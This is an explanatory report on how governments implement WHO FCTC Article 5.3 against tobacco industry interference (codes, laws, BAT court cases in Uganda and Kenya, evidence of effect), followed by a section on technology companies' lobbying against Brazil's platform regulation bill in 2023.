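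The third safeguard is to turn down partnerships and voluntary deals, including harmless-sounding joint campaigns against youth smoking and any code of conduct that companies offer in place of an enforceable law. Officials should also refuse draft legislation that the industry wrote or helped to write. This safeguard would have ruled out both BAT's redraft of Decree 30 and its advertising code. *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (Sy, 2021) gives a more recent example from Benin, where the government turned down Codentify, a cigarette-tracking system that came out of the industry, in 2020.

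Eleven of the 34 smaller recommendations deal with conflicts of interest. Under these, officials should declare and sell any direct interest in tobacco companies, accept no payments, gifts or services from them, and follow a code of conduct when dealing with them. Ministries should keep industry employees off advisory committees and treaty delegations, and should not hire contractors whose other work conflicts with tobacco policy. Bahrain's health ministry followed this approach in 2014 when it refused a seat on the national anti-smoking committee to a business association that had invested in tobacco.

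The Guidelines are weaker on officials who leave to work for the industry. Departing officials should tell their institution if they intend to take such a job within "a specified period", but the Guidelines do not set the length of this period or bar officials from taking the job during it.

The fifth recommendation is to require companies to report regularly on production, market share, marketing, revenue, lobbying, charity and political donations. It also calls for a register of lobbyists and affiliated organisations, penalties for companies that give false information, and public access to the information collected. A ministry with such a register could check who funds a farmers' association before reading its letter.

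The sixth recommendation covers corporate charity. Officials should not endorse it, take part in it or accept contributions, except for payments required by a law, a legal settlement or a binding agreement. Governments should also stop companies from publicising their charity beyond what the law requires them to report. An official who followed this advice would have stayed away from the palace ceremony for Philip Morris's mobile laboratories in Manila.

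The seventh recommendation is that investment and finance ministries should give tobacco companies no incentives, privileges or special tax exemptions. For example, a country that offers a tax holiday to every new factory should exclude cigarette factories. However, the Guidelines also acknowledge that states have a sovereign right to set their own economic and tax policy, which a finance ministry could cite if it disagrees with the recommendation.

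A government that owns a tobacco company should treat it like any other. Officials who regulate cigarettes should not also manage the company, and its staff should not sit on the country's delegation to treaty meetings. The conflict of interest remains under state ownership because the treasury gains from every packet sold.

The Guidelines leave enforcement to each government. They suggest protecting whistleblowers and allowing complaints to an ombudsman and court action. They leave open whether the treaty's members should negotiate a separate protocol on interference.

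### How countries made the advice binding

The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index's *WHO FCTC Implementation of Article 5.3* lists laws, codes or guidance from 31 countries. It omits Kenya's regulations, and many entries cover only one or two of the recommendations. One of the newest entries is the Cook Islands' 2024 tobacco law, which rules out partnerships with the industry and bans direct and indirect industry contributions to public officials and candidates.

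The Philippines used its civil service rules. *Protection of the Bureaucracy Against Tobacco Industry Interference* (2010), a joint circular from the Civil Service Commission and the Department of Health, covers all national and local government officials and employees, as well as state colleges and some state-owned corporations. Breaking the circular is a ground for disciplinary action anywhere in the civil service, whereas a health ministry acting alone could not have disciplined a customs officer or a mayor's staff.

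The circular defines the tobacco industry broadly, to include retailers, front groups, and lawyers, scientists and lobbyists who work to further the industry's interests. Officials must not accept contributions, a term that includes research funding, legal advice and policy drafts. New officials who hold a position in a tobacco company must resign from it within 30 days of taking office and sell their shares within 60. But for officials who leave for tobacco industry jobs, the circular copies the Guidelines' phrase "a specified period of time" without specifying one.

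Each agency then had to write the rules into its own code of conduct, and some took years. The foreign ministry adopted them for all its overseas posts in May 2013, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Department of Foreign Affairs Memorandum on CSC-DOH Joint Memorandum Circular No. 2010-01* (2013). The Philippine Department of Agriculture, which deals with tobacco farmers, issued its *Amendment to Administrative Order No. 07, Series of 2009* (2015) more than four years after the circular.

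### One meeting under the Philippine rules

When a cigarette manufacturer asks to meet an official in the Philippine health department, the official must first ask the company to explain in writing what it wants to discuss, and then decide whether the meeting is strictly necessary for regulating, supervising or controlling the industry. A proposal to explore "shared goals in public health" would not meet this test, but a question about whether printers can produce new picture warnings by the deadline could, because a deadline that nobody can meet is hard to enforce.

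If the official agrees to meet, the department sets the agenda and asks for the name and position of each attendee. It tells the company in writing that the meeting does not imply partnership, dialogue or collaboration, and that the company may not misrepresent it. The meeting takes place on government premises. An official chairs it, keeps it short and can end it at any point. A government lawyer must attend to advise. Anyone may take photographs for the record, but the company may not use them for publicity.

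Suppose a tobacco company's lawyer offers an official a replacement clause during a meeting. The official has to refuse it, because a policy draft counts as a contribution. The company can still explain why a proposed deadline is too short, and the department can then write its own clause.

The department writes the official minutes and may record the conversation to help prepare a transcript. It must file the transcript and release it to anyone who asks. Agencies must also report their dealings with the industry, including any privileges they gave and any donations the industry offered, and make copies available to the public. If the company later tells the press that the department has agreed to a delay, the department must publicly correct the claim. Follow-up questions go through the department, and the official should avoid private calls and emails with the company's staff.

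A ministry could copy most of this at little cost, though a small municipal office may struggle to find a lawyer for every meeting. The procedure has two larger gaps. The official who receives the request also decides whether the meeting is necessary, and no outsider reviews that decision. The circular also sets no deadline for publication and does not require the agency to announce meetings beforehand, so a journalist might learn of a meeting only after the rule has changed.

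### Uganda, Kenya and India

Uganda wrote its protections into law in the Tobacco Control Act of 2015. According to Ralston and colleagues, the Act limits officials' contact with the industry, rejects partnerships and voluntary agreements, restricts preferential treatment and requires companies to report to the national body that coordinates tobacco control. Barry and colleagues note that it applies across government departments but leaves out two of the recommendations, on raising awareness and on state-owned firms. It also lacks guidance on which meetings count as necessary. Of the three countries Ralston and colleagues studied, only India had written such guidance.

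Kenya used regulations, which a minister makes under powers granted by parliament. The Government of Kenya's *Tobacco Control Regulations, 2014* require at least two public officers to attend any meeting with the industry, which makes private agreements harder to reach. Any officer who takes part must write a formal record and submit it on request to the relevant authorities, including the Cabinet Secretary (minister). Officers who have declared an interest may not attend these meetings, join the deliberations or try to influence colleagues. Public bodies involved in tobacco control must report each year to the Tobacco Control Board on the industry's lobbying, charity and political contributions.

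The Kenyan regulations also require public authorities to keep the industry out of the development of tobacco laws and policies, except at public forums where it presents its case. Companies can still speak, but rivals, health groups and journalists can hear what they say and reply.

In India, 13 states had issued orders on Article 5.3 by 2019, before the central health ministry adopted a code of conduct in 2020. Barry and colleagues point out that the code binds only that ministry. It does not cover the finance, trade and agriculture officials whom tobacco companies often prefer to approach.

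### The companies' court cases

In 2016 BAT's Ugandan subsidiary asked the country's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the new Tobacco Control Act. The company argued that the Act singled out the tobacco industry and in effect banned people from trading in and consuming a legal product, according to PML Daily's *Court quashes BAT's petition against Tobacco Control Act* (2019). The Center for Health, Human Rights and Development (CEHURD), a Ugandan group, joined the case on the government's side. Its *Litigating Tobacco Control in Uganda* explains that the group feared a BAT victory would harm public health.

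Five judges unanimously rejected the petition in May 2019. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *BAT Uganda Ltd. v. Attorney General* (2019), the court thought BAT had either misconceived its case or brought it in bad faith, as part of a global strategy against tobacco laws. It ordered BAT to pay the government's costs. The ruling left in place provisions including picture warnings covering at least 65 per cent of the pack and a ban on smoking in indoor public places.

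In April 2015, BAT went to court against Kenya's limits on contact between officials and the tobacco industry, making three main arguments. It said the health minister had no power to make such rules, because the Tobacco Control Act of 2007 never mentions this contact. It said the rules were discriminatory, because no other industry faced them, including others that sell harmful products. It also said the rules went further than necessary, because the government could publish who was lobbying whom and adopt sensible conflict-of-interest rules without excluding the industry altogether.

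The High Court rejected all three arguments in March 2016. Parliament had given the minister wide powers to make regulations that advanced the Act's aims, which include protecting people's health. The judge thought the regulations could treat the industry differently because science had linked its products to disease and death. She also remarked that Kenya's public officers were "not famous for their integrity". The regulations did not exclude the industry, she said, because they still allowed contact that was strictly necessary. A legislature can avoid the dispute over the minister's powers by putting the limits on contact in the act itself, as Uganda's did.

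The Court of Appeal agreed in February 2017. It accepted that the rules treated tobacco companies unequally, but held that the constitution prohibits only unfair discrimination, and that these rules were fair because they had a public health purpose and applied to every company in the industry. Zhou (2017), in *Court of Appeal of Kenya rejects BAT challenge to Tobacco Control Regulations*, adds that the court found no breach of the right to peaceful assembly, because the rules only required contact to be accountable and transparent.

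BAT then appealed to the Supreme Court of Kenya, the country's highest court. In *British American Tobacco Kenya PLC v Cabinet Secretary* (2019), the court applied a constitutional test under which any limit on a right must be reasonable and justifiable. One factor is whether the government could have achieved its purpose by less restrictive means. The court held that it was not enough for BAT to object in general terms that the limits failed the test, and that a health minister could not sensibly make such rules without considering what tobacco does to people. It upheld the limits.

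The Supreme Court left BAT's strongest point partly unanswered because it did not compare the contact limits with the company's proposed alternative of open lobbying and conflict-of-interest rules. The High Court's observation that contact was regulated and not banned partly answers this point, but a court elsewhere might want evidence that transparency alone had failed. All three courts relied on the harm that tobacco does, so a government that wanted similar limits for another industry would also need evidence of that industry's harm.

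BAT also complained about consultation, arguing that officials had made up their minds before hearing the industry. It lost because it had attended the public meetings and sent written submissions. Zhou reports that, in the Court of Appeal's view, a right to take part did not mean that BAT's opinions had to "carry the day". New Vision's *BAT petitions court over govt restrictions on tobacco* describes a similar complaint BAT made when Uganda issued detailed regulations under its Act. A government that restricts private meetings therefore needs proof that it gave companies a public hearing.

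BAT won some smaller points in Kenya. The High Court struck out a duty to disclose market share, which is on the Guidelines' list, because a company would have needed to know its rivals' sales to comply. It also struck out the general penalty for breaking the regulations, a fine of up to 500,000 shillings or three years in prison, because Kenyan law does not allow such heavy penalties in regulations. Neither ruling affected the limits on contact.

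A commentator for AfricanLII (2019), who had followed tobacco industry lawsuits for years, saw African courts becoming more confident in dismissing them. The cases still took up governments' time and money. In Kenya, the High Court and the Court of Appeal each told both sides to pay their own costs, so the government had to pay its lawyers even though it had mostly won. The government had published its regulations in December 2014, and Tobacco Tactics reports that the litigation stalled them until November 2019. According to Kenya's official law reports, another court later reviewed the Supreme Court's judgment, but Tobacco Control Laws' *Tobacco Control Regulations, 2014* (2014) still listed the regulations as in force in December 2025.

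## How well did the tobacco safeguards work?

Courts upheld Kenya's limits on contact with the tobacco industry, but that doesn't show that officials followed them. A safeguard can fail because a government never adopts it or because officials ignore it. Even if officials follow it, the country may still end up with weak laws and just as many smokers. There is good evidence on whether governments adopted the safeguards, some on whether officials followed them, and little on whether the safeguards strengthened laws or improved health.

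### How much of the advice governments adopted

Governments that belong to the FCTC report regularly on their actions, including whether they protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. In the 2021 round, 73 per cent said they had adopted or implemented some measures to do so in the previous three years, up from 72 per cent in the round before. However, *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) reports that governments had carried out only 16 per cent of the Guidelines' recommendations.

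That figure comes from Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*. They checked the reports of 155 governments against tobacco laws, codes of conduct, and international data on political donations and conflicts of interest. They also emailed the 104 governments that claimed to have acted, and received 15 replies. They scored governments on 24 of the 34 detailed recommendations, leaving out those that overlapped with others or dealt with matters such as subsidies and state-owned tobacco companies. A government earned a point for each recommendation it had carried out, fully or partly, by January 2015. An unwritten practice counted if the government followed it consistently. Together, the 155 governments earned 16 per cent of the available points, or 20 per cent excluding those that had done nothing.

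The two figures are compatible because one counts governments and the other counts recommendations. If every government had carried out four of the 24 recommendations, all of them could have reported "some measures", but the implementation rate would still have been 17 per cent. The actual pattern was similar. Among governments that had done anything, 38 per cent had carried out three recommendations or fewer, and only eight governments had carried out more than half. The lower figure is more useful for judging protection, because a company that finds one route closed can try another.

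The governments' own reports were unreliable. Twenty-eight governments described measures unrelated to Article 5.3, while 31 reported no action although they already had relevant rules on political donations or conflicts of interest. Most of the points came from such general rules, which governments had written for other reasons. These rules are often weakest for the most senior officials. Of 61 governments with a general rule on gifts, 27 exempted the head of state and 13 exempted ministers. Turkey's limit on gifts was ten times a minister's salary.

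Rules written specifically for tobacco tended to cover only the health ministry. Only 12 governments had a formal rule against accepting the industry's help with drafting, and only two of these explicitly applied it to other ministries. A rule limited to the health ministry would have done little to stop BAT in Uzbekistan, where the company turned to the deputy prime minister after the health ministry refused its redraft.

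Fooks and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 per cent figure may be too low, because unwritten practices rarely appear in documents and the team did not examine freedom of information laws or local rules. But the scoring raises the figure, because a partial measure counted as much as a complete one. The figure is also more than a decade old, and Ethiopia, Uganda and Peru have since written parts of Article 5.3 into law. Assunta counts nine countries that have done so. In December 2024 Canada adopted guidance for about 350,000 federal officials.

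### What officials knew and did

Ralston and colleagues compared Ethiopia, India and Uganda using about 115 interviews with officials, campaigners and researchers. All three countries had adopted measures under Article 5.3, so their officials should have known more about it than most. Health officials knew the rule and strongly supported it. Officials in trade, finance and agriculture usually accepted that a tobacco company's interests conflict with public health, but few concluded that they should limit their own contact with the industry. One Ugandan trade official said, "you have to support the economy".

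Uganda is an important case because its 2015 Act covers every department. For *‘That is a Ministry of Health thing’* (2022), Male, Ralston and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and ten people from non-governmental organisations there in summer 2019, two years after the Act took effect. Interviewees from the trade and environment ministries knew of no measures in their own departments. One official called the law "alien" to everyday work, and an agriculture official said there was no way the ministry would keep the tobacco industry out of its meetings. The Act created a committee to bring the ministries together at least every three months, but one interviewee said it was inaugurated only in April or May 2019 and had met once.

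*‘They have a right to participate as a stakeholder’* (Hirpa, Ralston and colleagues, 2022) found almost no awareness of Article 5.3 outside the health sector in Ethiopia, based on interviews with 21 people, ten from health agencies and seven from other parts of government. Article 5.3 also seemed to conflict with a 2004 cabinet directive, which tells ministers to consult widely on draft laws and make sure that all opinions are reflected. Officials at the food and drug regulator knew Article 5.3 well, but they invited the tobacco industry to discuss the new tobacco law because they expected the cabinet to hold it up otherwise.

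Hirpa and colleagues think the conflict was avoidable, because the directive requires consultation with organised groups only "if found necessary". A lawyer could have read that phrase together with the rule that allows contact with the tobacco industry only when "strictly necessary", but nobody had given the officials that reading. A ministry that restricts contact with an industry needs to explain in the same document how the restriction fits with its existing duty to consult.

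In India, one state health official said the written guidance on contact with companies had helped in telling them that a meeting was not a partnership. The guidance had less effect outside the health department. An official in Karnataka, a tobacco-growing state, remembered receiving a notice not to interact with the industry but had forgotten the details. In Bangladesh, the proposed measures had stalled. According to a study summarised by Ralston, Bialous and Collin, officials' ties to tobacco companies had obstructed the measures, and the government's small tobacco control unit lacked the authority to push them through.

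An official who meets cigarette companies every week may not admit it in an interview. Interviews are better evidence of ignorance, since few civil servants would pretend not to know a law that binds them. The samples are small, however, and the researchers found many interviewees through their own contacts and other interviewees' suggestions. The interviews can therefore show that many officials outside health did not know the rule, but not what proportion of a country's civil service did not know it.

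Outside help has not clearly solved the problem. The British government gave £15 million to FCTC 2030, a programme that supported 15 low- and middle-income countries between 2017 and 2021. Siddiqi, Elsey and colleagues (2023), in *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control 2030*, surveyed the officials responsible for the treaty in 14 of them. The bodies meant to coordinate ministries were working in four countries, and only partly or not at all in the other ten.

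Siddiqi and colleagues also scored how much help each country received and how much progress it made. Countries that received more advice and training made more progress on smoke-free rules, with a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. For governance, which covers coordination between ministries and protection from the industry, the correlation was 0.33, too weak to distinguish from chance in so few countries. The governance help may still have been useful. Every country received a lot of it, which leaves little variation to measure, and average progress was higher on governance than in any other area. But that average corresponded roughly to having drafted plans and policies, which falls short of enforcing them. The programme also had no baseline, and most of the data came from one official in each country.

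The Ugandan interviews are somewhat encouraging. The researchers brought printed copies of the Guidelines, and several officials became interested after reading them. A trade official saw that the advice against preferential treatment applied to the ministry's work. Another, from the ministry responsible for labour and social development, already had doubts about the industry and asked for a copy. Giving the relevant officials two printed pages costs very little, but their interest during an interview does not show that they would turn down a company's invitation.

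Ralston and colleagues suggest that rules written only for tobacco may strengthen other ministries' belief that tobacco is the health ministry's responsibility. They see more value than many campaigners do in general codes for the whole civil service. But the findings on gifts show that general codes are not enough on their own, since many exempt the people with the most power. The Philippines combined the two by adding tobacco rules to its civil service disciplinary rules, and its later record shows how much that approach can achieve.

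### What the Interference Index measures

The civil society groups that compile the Interference Index answer 20 questions about their own governments. The questions cover the industry's part in policymaking, its charitable activities, the benefits it receives, unnecessary contact, transparency, conflicts of interest, and preventive measures such as codes of conduct. The points add up to a score out of 100, and a higher score means weaker protection. The first global edition covered 33 countries in 2019. The 2025 edition covers 100, with scores from 14 for Brunei to 98 for the Dominican Republic.

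Ninety of those countries had also appeared in the previous edition, in 2023. Protection worsened in 46 of them, improved in 34 and stayed the same in ten, even though most of the world's governments had by then been bound by Article 5.3 for well over a decade.

The Philippines' score worsened from 58 points in 2021 to 70 in 2025, although its 2010 circular remained in force. In 2025 it scored 9 on preventive measures, where the best mark was 6 and the worst 25, but 20 on interference in policymaking, the worst mark in the survey, which it shared with China. Assunta blames departments outside health, particularly social welfare and agriculture, for setting the circular aside. The health department, whose secretary attended the ceremony for Philip Morris's mobile laboratories, has since said it will continue to protect the government from the industry's influence. Civil service discipline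 probably offers much less protection when cabinet members and the president's family accept a tobacco company's gift in public.

New Zealand fell from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in 2025. The coalition that took office in November 2023 repealed a law that would have permanently banned tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards. A PMI lobbyist attended the new ministers' swearing-in, and the new transport minister had been a corporate affairs manager for the company in New Zealand from 2011 to 2014. The health department had guidance on Article 5.3, but it did not apply to the whole government, and the industry did not have to register its lobbyists. The high rank seems to have depended heavily on who was in office. Fooks and colleagues had warned that a new administration can easily drop unwritten commitments.

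The Index's total score can't show whether safeguards reduce interference because it combines measures of both. A government that adopts a code improves its score even if officials ignore it, so countries with more safeguards would tend to score better overall even if safeguards had no effect.

Comparing the separate parts of the score does not solve this, because researchers can score only the interference they can see. Egypt received 2 points for interference in policymaking, one of the best marks in the survey, but it did badly on preventive measures, with 22, and received the worst possible mark for transparency. Perhaps the companies left Egyptian policy alone, or perhaps they influenced it where no outsider could find out. A country with active journalists and open records may look worse than one where meetings go unrecorded.

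Comparisons between countries also call for caution because companies may lobby hardest where a government is about to pass a strong law, which would make effective ministries look weak. A different group scores each country, and some groups may be strict while others are lenient toward an ally in the health ministry. Changes within one country are therefore more informative, but they still cannot separate the effect of a code from that of an election.

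### Legislators outside the rules

Several of the worst recent cases involve parliaments. In March 2026 the WHO's website for the treaty published *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses*, a review of interviews with six tobacco control advocates from different regions. It reports that the safeguards frequently don't cover legislators, even in countries where ministries follow strict rules. Six interviews can't establish how common this is, but the formal rules in several countries do leave legislators out.

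Canada's 2024 guidance does not apply to members of parliament, senators or their staff, because they do not count as public service representatives. The Dutch civil service code refers to Article 5.3 but does not cover members of parliament, who are elected. Both countries' rules for ministries are among the more developed in the world. The Guidelines cover legislators, so the gap comes from how countries have implemented them.

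Even a law that covers the whole government may not change what a parliamentary committee does. In April 2025, when Uganda's Tobacco Control Act had been in effect for eight years, a committee finalising a tax bill invited BAT, a leaf tobacco company, a manufacturers' association and the American Chamber of Commerce to comment on tobacco taxes. The Act required someone to decide first that this contact was strictly necessary, even if the committee could argue that it was only hearing from taxpayers and that an open hearing is better than a private meeting.

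Legislators have a better case than civil servants for resisting a strict rule on contact with the industry. Voters elect them to listen to people who object to the government's plans, including cigarette factory workers, and a government could use a ban on contact to silence the opposition. Disclosure is easier to defend, but it has limits. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed a three-year delay to standardised cigarette packs. The country's anti-corruption commission later released documents showing that the members had copied lobbyists' written arguments into the bill's explanatory notes, but the packs still arrived three years late.

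In November 2024 Peru adopted a tobacco law that bars the industry from taking part in developing or carrying out tobacco policy, but this safeguard came too late to protect the law itself. While Congress was debating the bill, industry representatives lobbied its members, and provisions for plain packaging and a ban on flavoured cigarettes were dropped.

### Effects on laws and smoking

Testimony that the treaty improved national laws is fairly strong. *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control* (Craig, Fong and colleagues, 2019) describes the work of an expert group that visited 12 countries in 2015 and 2016 and interviewed about 350 people, most of them government officials. The group asked whether each measure would have happened without the treaty and, if so, whether it would have been as quick and as strong. Interviewees in every country said that the treaty had sped up tobacco legislation.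 Kenya, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Iran and Madagascar passed their first national tobacco control laws after joining the treaty. In Iran, three attempts to pass a law had failed before the country ratified the treaty in 2005, and the law passed the following year.

This evidence concerns the whole treaty, which gave health ministries model rules, deadlines and an international obligation to cite, as well as the safeguards. It is also biased, because the experts deliberately chose countries that had already made some progress, and many of the interviewees had spent years working on the treaty. People are not good at judging what would have happened without something they helped to build. The sequence of events in Iran is more persuasive than the interviewees' opinions, although a change in domestic politics could also explain it.

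Two statistical studies of smoking reach opposite conclusions. In the *BMJ* in 2019, Hoffman and colleagues analysed cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries that accounted for more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes. They projected the earlier trend forward and found that global consumption did not fall faster after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. Relative to the projection, annual consumption per adult fell by over 1,000 cigarettes in high-income countries and rose by over 500 in low- and middle-income countries.

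In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Paraje and colleagues examined how many people smoked in 171 countries and when each country ratified the treaty. They concluded that ratification had reduced smoking, and estimated that over a decade it led to about 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more people who had quit.

The two studies measured different things, so both could be partly right. Cigarette sales can hold steady while fewer young people take up smoking, if existing smokers smoke more or populations age. The *BMJ* study's global comparison has no group of countries untouched by the treaty, so other changes after 2003, such as rising incomes in Asia, could hide an effect. The later study benefits from countries having ratified at different times, but governments that were already turning against smoking may have ratified sooner, and the researchers could not observe that directly.

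Neither study can separate the effect of Article 5.3 from that of the rest of the treaty, because every country accepted them together and the Guidelines appeared in the same year for everyone. With so few of the recommendations in place, a weak result for the treaty would also be little evidence of what the safeguards could do if governments used them. A better test would compare countries that adopted binding contact rules in different years with similar countries that had no such rules, to see whether the adopters' later tobacco laws became stronger or passed sooner. Researchers would need to measure the laws themselves, because the Index score already includes the rules.

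Some evidence bears on whether the safeguards worked but doesn't settle it. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine describes a study that compared governments' progress on policies against chronic disease with a set of national indicators, and linked greater corporate influence to slower progress. However, the researchers devised the indicators themselves, and the study covers many industries. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* points out that Britain has some of the world's most advanced tobacco policies and also ranks high on implementing Article 5.3. But a government determined to reduce smoking would probably do both, so this alone cannot show whether one helped the other.

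Campaigners credit the Index with some new laws. *Integrating Tobacco Industry Monitoring into National Tobacco Control Monitoring* (Dela Rosa, 2025), a presentation for the centre that produces the Index, quotes advocates from Peru and Botswana who used its findings to persuade legislators to add protections against the industry. An academic at the University of Bath says that Scotland and Wales now separate industry-linked submissions from other consultation responses, as the British edition had recommended. These success stories come from the Index's own producers, but the Scottish and Welsh change is specific enough for others to check. It is also easy to copy, because officials still receive the industry's submissions and can read them knowing who sent them.

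### Where the safeguards held

The safeguards worked most clearly where officials could point to a specific legal prohibition. Botswana's tobacco law requires the government to disclose the agenda, attendance and outcome of meetings with the industry. In 2025 its health ministry rejected a proposal from African Global Health, a group with tobacco links that promoted e-cigarettes as a way to reduce harm. Ethiopia's law prohibits charitable contributions from tobacco companies, and in 2024 regional authorities acted to close a community hall that Japan Tobacco's local subsidiary had sponsored in Sidama. The customs commission also broke with Japan Tobacco that year, only five years after Hirpa and colleagues had found customs officials defending cooperation with the company, so attitudes outside the health sector can change.

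*One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* also concludes that binding rules produce more consistent results than voluntary guidance. Uganda shows that a binding rule is not enough. For almost ten years its government has been drafting regulations to explain the Act's limits on contact, so officials who want to obey still have to guess which meetings are necessary. Nepal's law forbids charity by tobacco companies, yet local authorities worked with a cigarette manufacturer on a project to improve farmers' soil. The people who receive such offers need to be told about the ban, and in a decentralised country many of them work far from the health ministry.

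Warnings to officials may work better during a dispute. The health minister chairs Brazil's national commission on the treaty, which includes 18 ministries. The government told Fooks and colleagues that the commission had countered lobbying of other departments by briefing them while specific policies were under attack. This is the government's own account, but it is plausible, because a trade official is more likely to read a note about an upcoming meeting than a three-year-old circular. Few governments have measured whether their training changes what officials do.

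Safeguards also held where someone outside the ministry could enforce them. Finnish campaigners got the industry's role in managing cigarette butts changed by complaining to the parliamentary ombudsman, who is independent of the government and can question it. Finland and its neighbours have strong institutions, and the same complaint procedure may do little in a country where the ombudsman has no staff. According to the 2026 review, campaigners who monitor the industry in Nigeria face legal harassment and credible threats to their safety. If a government leaves enforcement to campaigners, a company or its allies may be able to stop it by intimidating a few people.

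The safeguards have been weakest where the state itself earns money from tobacco. Lebanon and Tunisia both cut tobacco taxes to support their state-owned companies. Publishing the minutes of every meeting would not have helped much in Tunisia, because the finance minister who set the tax also chaired the board of one of the companies that wanted it lower.

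## What have technology companies done to influence Brazil's AI and platform bills?

Brazil has no general law on lobbying, so a technology company does not have to register the people it sends to Congress, report whom they meet or disclose what it spends, although some officials must publish their meetings. Most of what the public knows about technology lobbying comes from journalists, who used entry logs, document metadata, internal company messages and interviews with lobbyists, many of whom were anonymous.

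Their work covers four bills, each of which must pass both the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill.

| Bill | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PL 2630/2020 | Duties of social media and messaging platforms (the "Fake News Bill") | Dead since 2024 |
| PL 2338/2023 | Artificial intelligence | Passed the Senate in December 2024; still in the lower house |
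| PL 2628/2022 | Safety of children online | Law since 2025 |
| PL 4675/2025 | Competition in digital markets | Passed the lower house on 3 December 2026; goes to the Senate |

### The fight over the platform bill

The Senate passed PL 2630 in 2020. A later version before the lower house would have required platforms to publish transparency reports, share liability for misleading advertisements, be responsible for some of what their users posted, and pay for the journalism they carried. The new government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took up platform regulation after 8 January 2023, when about 4,000 people stormed the buildings of Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidency to demand the reversal of his election. According to the federal police, that demand was based on false information that had spread online.

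Agência Pública's *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025) examined the Digital Citizenship Institute. The institute, a non-profit supported by technology trade groups, ran the secretariat of the digital caucus in Congress. File metadata show that its coordinator wrote at least 12 suggested amendments on 6 April 2022, the day the lower house was due to consider fast-tracking the bill. Various deputies then submitted them. The changes included a later start date for the law, an end to the joint liability of advertising providers, and weaker transparency duties to protect trade secrets.

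Metadata is strong evidence of who wrote a text and when. A Philippine official would have had to refuse such a draft from a tobacco company, but a Brazilian deputy could accept it from a technology lobbyist. Whether the institute was a front group depends on whether deputies knew whom it represented. At least one deputy, Maurício Marcon, was not deceived, since he remembered its envoy as the "representative of all" the companies.

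On 25 April 2023 the lower house voted to fast-track the bill. Party leaders had planned the final vote for the next day but postponed it to 2 May. Also on 25 April, YouTube, which Google owns, told its video creators that the bill could give the government control over core aspects of the platform, and encouraged them to speak out. Between 27 April and 2 May Google spent more than $350,000 on advertising against the bill, including about $111,000 for a full-page notice in the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo*. In Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025), journalists from the news outlet Núcleo report that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took out full-page newspaper advertisements and advertised against the bill at the capital's airport.

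On 1 May, a public holiday, Google placed two messages on its Brazilian home page that linked to its arguments against the bill. In one, it told users that the bill "could worsen your internet experience". Google handles about 85 per cent of searches in Brazil, so millions of people saw the messages. The National Consumer Secretariat ordered Google to remove them or pay about $175,000 for every hour it delayed.

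Google's home page link became the best-known episode of the campaign, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Boletim da Liberdade, a free-market news site, kept a public tally of deputies' positions called the "Censorship Scoreboard". The tally recorded what deputies said in public, and some asked the site to change their entries because voters were pressing them so hard. On 26 April it showed 236 deputies in favour and 193 against. By 29 April, two days before the link appeared, it showed 223 in favour and 228 against.

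The work of Meta's staff with the evangelical caucus, one of the largest blocs in Congress, better explains the shift. Three people inside the company told Agência Pública that Meta's lobbyists had led the effort. At a meeting in the week of 20 April, Sóstenes Cavalcante, an evangelical deputy, received a paper from Meta arguing that a duty to prevent potentially illegal content could lead to bans on Bible passages. One of its examples was Leviticus 20:13, which prescribes death for sex between men. Eli Borges, who led the caucus, says he then mobilised religious leaders around the country, and they began calling deputies.

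The fear had some basis, since a platform that faces heavy fines may well remove too much. But Meta itself would have decided which posts to remove, so Meta was partly predicting its own conduct in the paper, and deputies could not easily check that prediction.

On 2 May the rapporteur, Orlando Silva, asked the house to take the bill off the agenda because he did not have the votes. A week later the messaging service Telegram told all its users in Brazil that the country was about to end freedom of expression. Arthur Lira, the speaker, then filed a criminal complaint against representatives of Google and Telegram, but the investigations stalled. In mid-June, six weeks after the vote collapsed, Google hired Michel Temer, president from 2016 to 2018. Núcleo's journalists describe him as an emissary against the bill, while according to the earlier investigation he handled the debate at the Supreme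 Court, which was considering when platforms are liable for what users post. Because he had been out of office for more than four years, only a very long cooling-off period (a time during which former officials may not lobby for companies they dealt with) would have stopped him.

Lira declared the bill dead in 2024. Lobbyists from different companies competed for the credit, and annual bonuses at Meta could exceed $175,000. This gives lobbyists a reason to exaggerate their influence, like the British American Tobacco employee who told the London head office that the company had written Kenya's law.

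Some of the other evidence is weaker. Agência Pública suspects that companies had a hand in a protest by a right-wing student group at Brasília airport, partly because an employee of the Digital Citizenship Institute photographed it, but that does not show that the institute organised the protest. One unnamed participant in the negotiations told Núcleo that there had been "a very clear quid pro quo" involving the construction of data centres. If that is right, the companies used investment as leverage, as BAT did in Uzbekistan, but nobody has published a document that supports the claim.

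### What the companies objected to

Google publicly argued that paying for news could make free services financially unviable, that the bill would end up protecting people who produce disinformation, and that it seriously threatened freedom of expression. The institute's coordinator also made the companies' case, telling Marcon that no AI system could make the judgements the bill required, so staff would have to review posts by hand and a wedding photograph might wait six months for approval. That is an exaggeration, but automated filters do make mistakes, and the bill would have made the consequences of each one worse.

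Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders replied that the bill drew on the European Union's Digital Services Act and regulated the transparency and accountability of platforms, not individual posts. When the companies warn about censorship, they leave out how much their own rules already determine what people may publish. Many deputies on the right had complained about this. Cavalcante said his party first met with the companies to demand that they restore pages they had taken down, and that relations improved because of PL 2630.

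The bill's supporters had commercial interests too. The Globo group, Brazil's largest media company, backed it fully in 2021, once it required platforms to pay for journalism. Silva defended the requirement as protection for a Brazilian industry against foreign companies that sign contracts abroad and escape Brazilian tax. Opponents called it a subsidy for broadcasters who were losing advertising to social media. Both descriptions could be true, and the requirement would have moved money from platforms to media companies whether or not it made information more accurate.

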